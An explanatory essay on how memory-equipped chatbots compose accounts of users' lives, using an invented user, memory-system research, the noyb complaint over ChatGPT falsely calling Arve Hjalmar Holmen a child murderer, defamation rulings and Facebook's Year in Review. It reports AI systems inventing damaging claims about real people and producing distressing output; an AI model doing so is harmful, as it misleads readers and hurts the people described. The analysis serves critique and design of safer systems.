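# Invented stories about a real user: what chatbots with memory say about the people they remember, and how to prevent harm

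## How a chatbot with memory comes to tell stories about its user

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. At first, ChatGPT started every conversation with no information from earlier ones. It gained a memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's short history of the feature. Memory here means information about a user that a chatbot saves and adds to the model's input in later conversations. It spares people from reintroducing themselves each time. It also allows a new kind of writing, in which a chatbot composes an account of a private person's life from a handful of facts. Such an account can mix real details with invented scenes, false causes and judgments that the person did not ask for.

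### An invented example

Suppose that a user named Helen has five memories stored with a chatbot. She works as a dispatcher for a bus company. She joined a rowing club in January. Her divorce became final in March. She has a brother, Paul, who lives in Leeds. She takes propranolol and wants reminders about refills. In December she asks for "the story of my year", and the chatbot produces this:

> In March your divorce became final, and the quiet of the flat was hard to bear. You took up rowing to get through it. The anxiety followed you to work, and you started on propranolol so you could face the night shifts. One evening in June you rang Paul from the depot car park in tears, and he drove down from Leeds that night. By autumn you had stopped waiting for someone to choose you.

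Helen and the reply are both made up. The claims in it fall into four kinds.

| Claim in the reply | What the memories hold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The divorce became final in March | The same | Stated |
| Helen took up rowing to get through the divorce | She joined the club in January, for no recorded reason | Rearranged |
| She takes propranolol for anxiety | The name of the drug | Inferred |
| She rang Paul in tears in June and he drove down that night | A brother named Paul, in Leeds | Invented |

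The error in the rowing sentence is the easiest to miss, because the divorce and the rowing club are both real and only the order and the cause are wrong. A rearranged account is a whole text of this kind. It uses real facts but changes their order, cause, setting or people, so the story it tells is false.

The propranolol claim is a guess, because doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, migraine and tremor as well as for anxiety, and Helen never said why she takes it. Nothing Helen told the chatbot supports the claim about the June phone call, though it could be true by coincidence. Both are cases of over-inference, which means making a claim about a user that the user's own statements don't support.

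The last sentence of the reply is harder to classify. It counts as invented, but no record of Helen's year could disprove it, because it is a judgment of her character worded as a report.

### From conversation to stored memory

A reply like Helen's is the end of a chain. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a test of errors in memory systems, divide the chain into four operations. Extraction pulls new facts out of a dialogue. Updating revises or deletes facts already in the store. Retrieval finds the memories that bear on the current request. Finally the system builds a prompt from them and the model answers. With D for the dialogue and q for the request, the steps combine as follows:

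M = U(E(D)), then y = A(R(M, q), q)

Here E, U and R are extraction, updating and retrieval, M is the resulting store of memories, and A is the model that writes the answer y. The dialogue D appears only in the first expression, so the model writes from the request and a selection of memories. If extraction dropped Helen's reason for taking propranolol, or supplied a wrong one, the model cannot detect the error when it writes.

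Real products don't follow the formula exactly, because they may also draw on old conversations directly. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two settings. "Reference saved memories" covers details such as a name or a dietary preference. "Reference chat history" lets ChatGPT use past conversations more loosely. For example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, that may shape the answer to a later question about lunch. Saved memories are more durable. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, a saved memory survives even when the user deletes the chat it came from, whereas information from chat history can change as the system revises what is useful.

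One of the two help pages describes saved memories as things the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The current one also includes details that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context. An entry on Helen's list therefore does not prove that she asked for it, or that she would have worded it that way.

Users have also become less directly involved in how memories are written. According to OpenAI, the 2024 version of ChatGPT wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. A more capable version followed in June 2026. It continually updates a broad summary, and users can switch back to the older list of separate items where that option exists.

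OpenAI built the new version partly because old memories become outdated. In its example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, once the date has passed, a memory that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. That will be right for most trips, but the announcement doesn't mention any step where the user confirms that they went. If Helen had told the chatbot in April that she planned to visit Paul in July, and then stayed at home, the same kind of revision would produce a memory of a visit that never happened.

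Summarizing memories can also create false connections between facts. A summary of Helen might read "has taken up rowing while recovering from a divorce", which suggests that the divorce led her to row. That false cause would then be in the store before anyone had asked for a story. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user asks for a way to pin exact memories so that the system cannot rewrite, merge or abstract them, though this user's concern is control over preferences.

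### Selection and context

OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that seems likely to help, rather than searching a user's whole history for every reply. It can draw on chats, saved memories, files and, for users who connect them, emails. OpenAI does not describe how ChatGPT ranks what it finds.

Research systems usually convert the request and each memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the memories whose numbers are closest to the request's. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A store might hold a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, along with a note that the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. Although both concern the same topic, a system answering a question about a headache may retrieve the friend's good experience and rank the warning too low,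 because closeness in topic is a poor guide to what a memory can prove.

Such a search also doesn't naturally come back empty, because some memories are always the closest, even when none of them answers the question. *Synthius-Mem* (2026), which recommends its own rival design, argues that retrieval systems handle the absence of evidence poorly, and that the most damaging result is a fact about the user that the user never disclosed. Despite the paper's interest in making this criticism, Helen's case clearly shows the difficulty. A search for what happened in June returns Paul, Leeds and the rowing club, but no note that nothing is recorded for June.

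The software then adds the selected memories to the context, which is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply. The context also includes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

### Why the model fills the gaps

A language model writes by continuing text, one small piece (a token) at a time. For a context c and a reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the reply is

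P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the context and on the words already written. The right-hand side includes nothing of Helen's actual year except the five facts that reached c. Everything else comes from patterns the model learned in training, and in writing about divorce, people often ring a sibling. Once the model has written "you rang Paul", the next words must fit that too, and a brother who comes to help fits well. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but together they describe an event that nobody reported.

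Some requests invite this more than others. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), which compares chatbot errors with psychiatric symptoms, points to missing information, vague or broad prompts, and prompts that contain an assumption. For example, both people and language models may confidently answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. A request for "the story of my year" has all three features. The chatbot has five facts to cover twelve months, and the request doesn't say what to include. It also assumes that the year has a story and that the chatbot knows enough to tell it.

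The word "story" causes much of the damage. If Helen had asked for a list of what the chatbot had stored, five lines would have been a complete answer. A story needs events that happen at a particular place and time, with one leading to the next. The stored memories contain two dates but no scenes or causes. They also contain no ending, because Helen's life is still going on, so the chatbot ends its reply with a lesson she has supposedly learned.

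None of this makes the June phone call inevitable. A model can write a short paragraph using only what it knows and ask Helen for more, and extra rounds of checking reduce errors. How often models still invent details has to be measured.

### Confabulation

Such errors are usually called hallucinations. De Boer and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for text, because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Confabulation is fluent, confident invention that fills a gap, with no intent to deceive. Psychiatrists know it mainly from patients with severe memory loss, for instance in dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, who may give a coherent but false account of their day.

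The comparison holds for outward behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with plausible details, and leading questions make this worse in both. Confabulating patients also tend to retrieve real memories in the wrong order, which de Boer and colleagues call temporal context confusion, and the rowing sentence in Helen's story shows the same kind of error. Both patients and models also tend to lose track of where information came from.

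Confabulation in patients and invention by chatbots have different causes. Patients who confabulate typically believe what they are saying, and illness has damaged their access to memories of their own lives. A language model has no memories of lived events and no awareness of being right or wrong. The chatbot did not forget Helen's June, because it never had a memory of that month. De Boer and colleagues add that chatbot memory is explicit and under the user's control. This describes the saved memories of 2024 better than it describes a process that rewrites a summary in the background.

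They describe a model that repeats an error from its training data as misinformed, not as confabulating. The same distinction applies when a chatbot repeats a false memory entry, whoever or whatever wrote the entry.

### How an invention comes back as a fact

Memory systems extract information from the whole conversation, including the chatbot's own replies. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant congratulates a user and wrongly recalls that the friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it and names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the name Mark anyway.

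A survey of errors in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, puts the loop into notation. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the next state of memory as

mₜ₊₁ = L(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where mₜ is the present memory, aₜ is what the agent has just done and oₜ₊₁ is what it observes afterwards. For a chatbot, aₜ is its own reply. The system's output is thus one of the ingredients of its next memory, and errors can accumulate from one round to the next.

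Ha and colleagues traced errors on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions attached, to the stage where they began. When the conversation held too little evidence and the system should have declined to answer, they attributed 97.7% of errors to the writing stage, where unsupported or overgeneralised content had entered the memory. But their procedure assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, even if the model could have held back later. The benchmark also consists of questions with short answers, and a request for a story gives the model far more room to invent details at the last stage.

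Suppose the June phone call gets into the chatbot's memory of Helen. In January she asks for help with a birthday card for Paul, and the chatbot suggests thanking him for the night he drove down from Leeds. This time the model is accurately repeating what the store contains, not confabulating, so a check of the card against the stored memories would find nothing wrong. Only the original conversations could show that Helen never told the chatbot this.

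### Truth and fitness

Before Helen's story went out, no person or system checked whether its claims had support or were appropriate to say to her. Writing about a user with neither check is unconstrained generation.

A text can fail one check and pass the other. If the story falsely said that Helen finished fourth in her first regatta in May, she might laugh and correct it, and the error would probably do her no harm. But suppose a bright, animated card reading "Your 2026: one divorce, one prescription!" opens on her phone while a colleague is looking over her shoulder. Every word comes from what she told the chatbot, but the card is still an emotionally unsafe output, meaning text likely to distress or destabilise the person it describes through its content, framing or timing, whether or not it is true.

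The checks also need different information. In principle, knowing what Helen stated and when is enough to check truth. Fitness depends on how she is doing now, who else can see the screen and what she wanted from the request, and most of that is missing from her five memories. To judge fitness well, a system might have to know much more about her than it needs to write the story.

### "Your Year with ChatGPT"

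Helen had to ask for her story, but in December 2025 OpenAI began to offer one. "Your Year with ChatGPT" is a year-end recap like Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual summary of what each listener played. Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025) is a journalist's account of the recap, dated December 22, the day its release was reported. The recap opened with a poem about the year, followed by the big themes of the journalist's conversations, usage statistics and a description of the journalist's chat style. It also included an award ("Most Likely to Turn a Phone Plan into a Philosophy"), a user archetype, a generated picture and a prediction for the year ahead.

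The recap depends on memory. According to OpenAI's FAQ for the product, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, users must have both "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history" turned on and have chatted more than an unspecified minimum amount. OpenAI offered the recap on Free, Plus and Pro plans in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and on Go, Plus and Pro plans in India, but not to business or education accounts. The recap leaves out temporary chats. It opens only when users tap an entry on the home screen or ask for it by name. The system may prepare some screens in advance, but it generates most of the recap when the user opens it.

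This design avoids some of what went wrong for Helen. Themes and message counts can be reported without inventing scenes in car parks, and ordinary software can count messages correctly. There is little to check an archetype or a prediction against. The FAQ covers eligibility, privacy and storage, but not accuracy. It says OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks, which would not exclude Helen's propranolol because she asked for it to be remembered.

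Even the usage statistics in a recap can embarrass a user. Android Authority's writer was ashamed to rank among the top 1% of users by messages sent and declined to print the total, though the article is joking in tone and recommends the feature as a bit of fun. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* reports that many people felt both validated and humbled. These are mild reactions to a fairly cautious product, and neither article examines how accurate the recaps were.

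Once a user opens a recap, it stays in their history as a conversation. ChatGPT's memory draws partly on past conversations, so a recap could in principle contribute to later memories. OpenAI's help pages do not rule this out.

No official 2026 edition appears to have come out by December 6, 2026. The September version of the FAQ still covers only 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October list no new edition. The first edition came out three days before Christmas, so the lack of a new one by early December tells us little about OpenAI's plans. TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), a Turkish news item, describes how people already make their own "ChatGPT Wrapped" with a prompt that asks for their interests, most frequent topics, personal goals and the important turning points of their year. To name a turning point, the model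 has to claim what changed someone's life and when, which puts it in much the same position as Helen's request did.

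## The view that statements about a real person must rest on evidence

When a chatbot names a turning point in someone's year, it makes a claim about a real person. On the simplest view of what went wrong with Helen's story, a chatbot should make such a claim only if it has evidence for it. The chatbot had no evidence for the June phone call, the anxiety or the reason for the rowing. On this view, it was wrong to include them whether Helen enjoyed the story or found it painful.

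The privacy group noyb has made this view a legal argument. Noyb is a non-profit in Vienna founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. It brings cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway.

The argument starts from the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A sentence that names a man and his home town and says he committed a crime is information relating to him, even if he is innocent. If false statements didn't count as personal data, a rule against inaccurate data would have nothing to apply to. The GDPR makes the organisation that handles personal data responsible for its accuracy, with no exception for text generated by a language model. On this argument, OpenAI is responsible for the accuracy of what ChatGPT says about a person, just as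 a bank is responsible for the accuracy of a customer's file.

There is also a moral case for putting the burden of proof on the company. It chose to offer a product that makes statements about people, and the product can leave out any statement that lacks evidence. The person described didn't make that choice but is still harmed if a statement is false.

### The accuracy principle

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets people require the controller to correct false statements about them.

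How strict the principle is depends on how "reasonable" is read. noyb has sometimes argued as if no chatbot could meet the principle. In AI News' *OpenAI faces complaint over fictional outputs* (2024), noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf says companies are currently unable to make chatbots like ChatGPT comply with EU law when they process data about individuals. Taken literally, that would stop chatbots from writing about real people at all. On a milder reading, a company breaks the rule when it skips a check it could reasonably have made. Helen's story fails even this test, because the system had only five memories to compare the phone call with.

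European regulators have partly sided with noyb. Their joint task force on ChatGPT found OpenAI's efforts to warn users that output may be biased or made up were useful for preventing misunderstanding but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The task force existed to coordinate national authorities, so its finding was an opinion and not a ruling against OpenAI.

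### The Holmen complaint

In August 2024 a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" He is not a public figure, and noyb's *Complaint* (2025) says that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that the case had shocked the nation, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

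None of this happened, but Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the three-year gap between the boys in the story was close to a real one in his family. Such details make a false story more dangerous, because they let a neighbour recognise him and may make the rest seem credible. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the reply and believe it.

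On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further) so that the model gives accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

noyb wanted the case decided in Norway. The complaint argues that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handles sales and has no real control over the model, and it accuses the Irish regulator of offering companies "protection by inaction". The case went to Ireland all the same. noyb (2025), on its page for the case, records an update on 30 June 2025 from the Irish Data Protection Commission, by then the lead authority, and lists nothing after that. Twenty months after the filing, the page still gave the status as pending.

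### Where the true details came from

Nobody has shown how ChatGPT came to include Holmen's home town and three sons, or that a memory feature played a part. noyb says memory was off at the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*.

The conversation itself is one possible source. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name. According to the BBC, noyb said the searches produced several different stories, all incorrect, and accepted that the searches could have influenced the answer about his children. noyb has published a screenshot of that answer but not the whole conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether Holmen had mentioned his family or his home town earlier.

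The details could also have come from the model's training data or from chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is an unsurprising guess for a man with a Norwegian name. Guessing three sons correctly would take more luck, but the reply never gives that number. It describes Holmen as the father of two boys and mentions a third son only as the victim of the attempted murder.

The murder story is also hard to trace. Some false accusations have an obvious origin. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, said that the German court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he had only written about. noyb searched newspaper archives for a similar link between Holmen and a murder case and found none. It says the false answer could be reproduced in other accounts but has not published evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

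The case therefore shows that a chatbot can mix a serious invented claim with correct facts about a private person, but it doesn't show how a chatbot with memory behaves. noyb's legal argument applies either way, because the accuracy principle covers the statement whether its true parts came from training, from memory or from a recent message.

### Correcting a falsehood that was never stored

Rectification works well for ordinary records. If a hospital has the wrong birth date for a patient, a clerk corrects the field, and later letters carry the right date. A language model has no such field for each person. What it learned in training is spread over billions of numbers, and it calculates each reply afresh. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that a chatbot can give out false information about someone at any time, even if that information isn't stored anywhere. The provider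 can forbid certain answers or topics, but there may be no false entry to correct.

Deleting a false reply also does little to prevent the next one. Suppose that each new account of a person has a probability p of containing an invented event, and that the accounts are independent. The probability of at least one invention in n accounts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 5%, the chance of at least one false account among twenty would be about 64%. Deleting the first false account would not change p for the others.

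A chatbot with memory can produce both kinds of falsehood. If the June phone call is saved in Helen's memories, it is much like the wrong birth date at the hospital, because she can point to the entry and the company can delete it. But when she asks for another story next December, the model may invent a different visit that no stored entry caused.

For generated text, the accuracy principle has to be applied before the reply reaches the user. The obvious method is grounding, which means giving the model source material about the person and requiring it to base its claims on that material. How well this works is a technical question for later. The complaint's remedy, fine-tuning, is less precise. It can make one false story about Holmen less likely, but he is a private man, and a model with no reliable information about him can accurately say only that it doesn't know who he is.

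### OpenAI's replies

When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received what noyb calls a "template-answer". More broadly, OpenAI has responded to false statements about people with warnings, blocking and improvements to its models.

ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's terms add that output may not accurately reflect real people. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli responds that a company can't remove a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't meet it. A general warning also applies equally to every sentence, so it would not have helped a stranger reading about Holmen tell that Trondheim was right and the murders were invented. Marking a particular sentence as a guess would be far more useful, and noyb's criticism of general warnings would not obviously apply to it.

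Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reported on noyb's first complaint about false output, filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024 over a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking hides false data but leaves it in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps to itself as well as data it shows. Blocking would also work badly for an assistant with memory. Helen wants the chatbot to know her name and talk about her life, and a block on her name would stop that as well as the invented stories.

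OpenAI's best answer is that ChatGPT has improved. The company told the BBC that the complaint concerned a version that had since gained online search, which improves accuracy. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the incorrect data may remain inside the model and that he can't find out because OpenAI doesn't properly answer requests for access to personal data.

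This is the weakest part of noyb's case. Its archive search found no source for the murder story, so it is quite possible that the model never stored the story in any form and made it up while answering. noyb would do better to argue that a model that invented one crime can invent another. Search reduces that risk for people described on web pages, but it doesn't help with Helen's June, because no web page describes it.

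### Why defamation law fits badly

Defamation law protects people from false stories that damage their reputation among other people. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court judge lists publication to a third party as one of the five elements of a claim. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a reply to a single user may be enough if the court treats the AI company as the speaker. That user must be someone other than the person in the story.

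Helen is the only reader of the story about her, so her claim would fail at once. Holmen, like Helen, received the false text about himself. His complaint describes the harm that could follow if the text leaked or if ChatGPT repeated it to people in his community. Data protection law can deal with that risk because its accuracy principle does not require publication.

Defamation law might protect Helen's brother, Paul, better than it protects her. If the story had said that Paul drove down from Leeds drunk, the chatbot would have made a damaging false statement about him to another person. Even then he might struggle to win a claim, because in England he would have to show serious harm to his reputation. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that this is difficult when a single reader saw the statement and didn't believe it. Helen,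 the only reader here, would know whether Paul had been drunk or had come at all.

Many of the inventions in such stories also do no damage to reputation. Nobody would think less of Helen for ringing her brother in tears. Being told something false about her own life might hurt her, but defamation law barely covers that kind of harm. Lawsuits over psychological injury are a separate matter, discussed later.

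### How courts have treated warnings

Defamation cases still help show whether a warning about errors protects the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, warnings helped OpenAI a great deal. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken this as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault and conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

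The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to draw many lessons from. But he observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

Two rulings from 2026 suggest that it isn't. In May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted two publishing companies an injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked the publishers to subscription scams by mixing in information about other firms. Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it, even if readers could disprove it by further research. The summary read as a complete answer and didn't hint that it might be unreliable.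 The court added that such summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The Munich court also thought that Google could have compared the summary with the web pages behind it. This is close to noyb's view that a generated statement needs support from its sources, though the judges relied on German law on the reputation of companies rather than the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

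Within days, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own statements, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. That reasoning would be harder to apply to Helen's story, since the claim that Paul drove down from Leeds did not appear on any website.

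The Delaware case, in which the court ruled in July, is at an earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google pointed to its warnings, but the court refused to consider their effect before it had evidence of their wording and who saw them. It distinguished the case from *Walters* partly because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence.

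The court also had to consider whether anyone other than Starbuck had received the statements. It inferred that others had, largely from his allegation that Google's AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's output is doubtful evidence of who received its statements, but at this stage the court asks only whether an allegation could possibly be true.

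A court applying the *Walters* test to Helen would probably find her even better placed than Riehl to spot the error, since she knows whether she rang Paul. She may be much less sure why she took up rowing. Experiments are needed to find out whether people come to accept such explanations of their own lives, since a warning at the bottom of the screen doesn't guarantee that they won't.

### When the user asked for a story

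A company might reply that Helen asked for a story, and that stories are not factual claims. This is right for some requests. If she asks for a story in which she and Paul are pirates, the chatbot needs no evidence that they ever captured a ship. The requirement for evidence should therefore apply only to what a reader would take as a statement of fact.

The Munich judgment contains a useful test for drawing that line. German courts interpret a statement by asking what an unprejudiced and reasonable audience would understand from its wording, its context and the circumstances visible to the reader. The speaker's private intention doesn't decide the matter. By that standard, the pirate tale is plainly fiction. But "the story of my year" is an ordinary way of asking for an account of what happened, and the reply begins with a real divorce in the right month. A reasonable reader would take the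 phone call in June as part of the same account.

The GDPR leaves room for a similar distinction. Article 5(1)(d) requires the correction of inaccurate data "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed", and an invented sea battle is not an error in a text meant to amuse. Under Article 85, each country also sets out exceptions for literary and artistic expression in its own law. It is unclear whether a chatbot's story for one reader would qualify.

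Requests that fall between fact and fiction, such as "write a short story based on my year", are harder. Helen would expect some invention but might not know which parts were invented. On this view, the chatbot must therefore make clear in the text what is fact and what is fiction. If the memory system later extracts "Paul drove down from Leeds in June" from a piece of fiction and stores it as a fact about Helen, that entry needs evidence like any other, whatever she originally asked for.

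Holmen's case doesn't test any of this, because "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is a factual question on any reading.

### What would settle the legal question

A ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union would settle how Article 5(1)(d) applies to generated text. The Court would have to decide whether a company breaks the accuracy principle when its model produces a false statement about an identifiable person and no stored record contains that statement. It would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable step, including whether a warning or a block is enough.

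Holmen's complaint could lead to a ruling by the Court of Justice. The Irish regulator would first have to decide the complaint, and one side would have to appeal. National courts can then refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). If that court agreed with noyb, the demand for evidence would apply to chatbots across the European Union, whether or not they have memory. If it held that the principle covers only stored data, Helen could have a false memory entry corrected but would have no claim over an invention that appeared once in a reply. Either way, because Holmen asked a plain question, the ruling might not settle how the principle applies when a user requests a story.

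In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into sexualised images that X's Grok chatbot had apparently generated. Its announcement describes the images as containing or involving personal data of real people, although the scenes in them are artificial. This suggests that the regulator thinks the GDPR can apply to invented content. However, the announcement only opens an inquiry and makes no finding, and the inquiry concerns intimate images rather than the accuracy of text.

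Legislators may change the law before any court rules on this question. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and noyb, which is campaigning against it, says it would change the definition of personal data on which the argument depends.

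## The view that even a true account can harm the person it describes

A rule requiring evidence for every statement would not have helped Eric Meyer, a web designer and writer whose six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, died of brain cancer in 2014. That December Facebook was promoting "Year in Review", an album of the past year that users could share with friends. Its default caption read "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." Meyer didn't make an album because of the year he had had. On 24 December Facebook put an advertisement for it in his feed anyway. The advertisement showed a photograph of Rebecca in a party-themed frame, with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

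In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, the essay he posted that day, Meyer accepted that the picture was accurate ("True enough") but wrote that it was still unkind to remind him so forcefully. He helped to make familiar the view that a system that tells people about their own lives has to get the facts right and also consider whether this person would want to hear them now, and in this form.

### Meyer's argument and Facebook's response

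Meyer didn't think anyone at Facebook had meant to hurt him. The code worked for most people, whose popular posts showed parties and holidays. *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (Shalby, 2014) explains that the feature chose posts by engagement, so a sad photograph with many likes could outrank a happy one. Meyer admitted that a program can't easily tell whether people liked a picture because it was hilarious or heartbreaking. KSL's *Facebook's 'Year in Review' brings up tragic events* quotes another parent hurt by the feature, whose preview put the "great year" caption with a picture of a son who had died in November at 15 months.

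He proposed two fixes. Facebook should not fill in a picture until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from the year. It should also ask people whether they would like a preview and, if they said no, whether to ask again later or never. He wrote that software could ask politely even if it might never reliably predict who wants to look back. The advertisement kept returning to his feed with new festive backgrounds, and he thought few people knew about the menu that could hide it. More generally, he wanted designers to plan for users who had had a bad year.

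Jonathan Gheller, the product manager for Year in Review, emailed Meyer to apologise before the story reached the newspapers. According to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app*, he said publicly that the app had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer grief. Meyer (2014), in *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, apologised in turn for the anger his essay had provoked against Gheller's team. He rejected the popular theory that the programmers must have been too young and privileged to know pain, pointing out that thoughtful designers across the web made the same mistake.

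Facebook later tried both filtering and user control. *Facebook memories* (Konrad, 2017) describes the company's research on "On This Day", a feature that shows people their old posts. Facebook was working to filter out posts about subjects such as violence and accidents, and it let users exclude particular people and dates. Konrad, a researcher at the company, conceded that a filter would miss good memories that had since turned bad, such as a cheerful post about the first day at a job the person has now left. The settings were there for those cases, and he promised to make them easier to find. Two years later, Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker interviewed 20 Facebook users who had recently seen a sensitive memory, and found that none of them knew the settings existed (*Designing for the Bittersweet*, 2022).

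### What a language model adds

Year in Review selected a photograph that Meyer had posted himself and added a cheerful caption. A chatbot also interprets what it selects. In its story about Helen, the chatbot presented the divorce as her reason for rowing and the propranolol as a sign of anxiety. Both were guesses, but if Helen does take the drug for anxiety, the second is true, and she learns from it that the chatbot has inferred a diagnosis she chose not to mention.

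A true account of a user's motives could also hurt them. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announces a feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. It warns that hundreds of pictures taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user actually goes out of love for their son. A user can laugh at that mistake and correct it. It could be much harder to read a correct guess, such as that the user spends weekends at the golf course to avoid being at home.

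Chatbots also assign traits to people. ChatGPT's 2025 recap, for example, gave users personal labels. India Weekly describes one user whose label reflected a habit of stress-testing AI systems and comparing ChatGPT with its rivals. Few people would mind that label, but software could also label someone "The Ruminator" based on forty late-night conversations about an ex-husband.

A chatbot with memory also appears to know the person. Many of the people Lustig and colleagues interviewed forgave Facebook because they believed it couldn't have known better. One woman saw a picture of her father-in-law with her grandson and asked how Facebook could have known it was the last one of them together. Helen can't excuse the chatbot that way, since she told it about the divorce herself. It may also seem to know things she never told it. Caswell (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile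 of you on its own* that the profile includes things the user never typed and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. Helen may therefore take a harsh sentence from it as the opinion of someone who has watched her for a year.

### How accurate text does harm

A true account can harm someone simply because it arrives at a bad time. Helen might enjoy a monthly summary on a Sunday evening, but the same summary at the start of a shift could stay on her mind while she dispatches buses. One of the Facebook users was at work when she saw a picture of her dead mother, and she was distracted for the rest of the day. Another, whose marriage had ended suddenly, said a happy memory of her ex-husband first thing in the morning could make her sad all day.

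Keeping memories up to date, as ChatGPT now tries to do, solves only part of this problem, because a correct date doesn't show what the date now means to someone. Gemini may also miss a change in the user's life. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on the feature, gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

Tone can do harm even when the user made the fact public. Meyer had signed up for ThinkUp, a service that reported on how people used their social networks. One of its first reports was about his "most popular shared link", the link to Rebecca's obituary. As he remembered it, the message added that people had loved what he had to say. Neutral wording doesn't always prevent this, because some people in the Facebook study felt that simply showing them a memory was cheerful.

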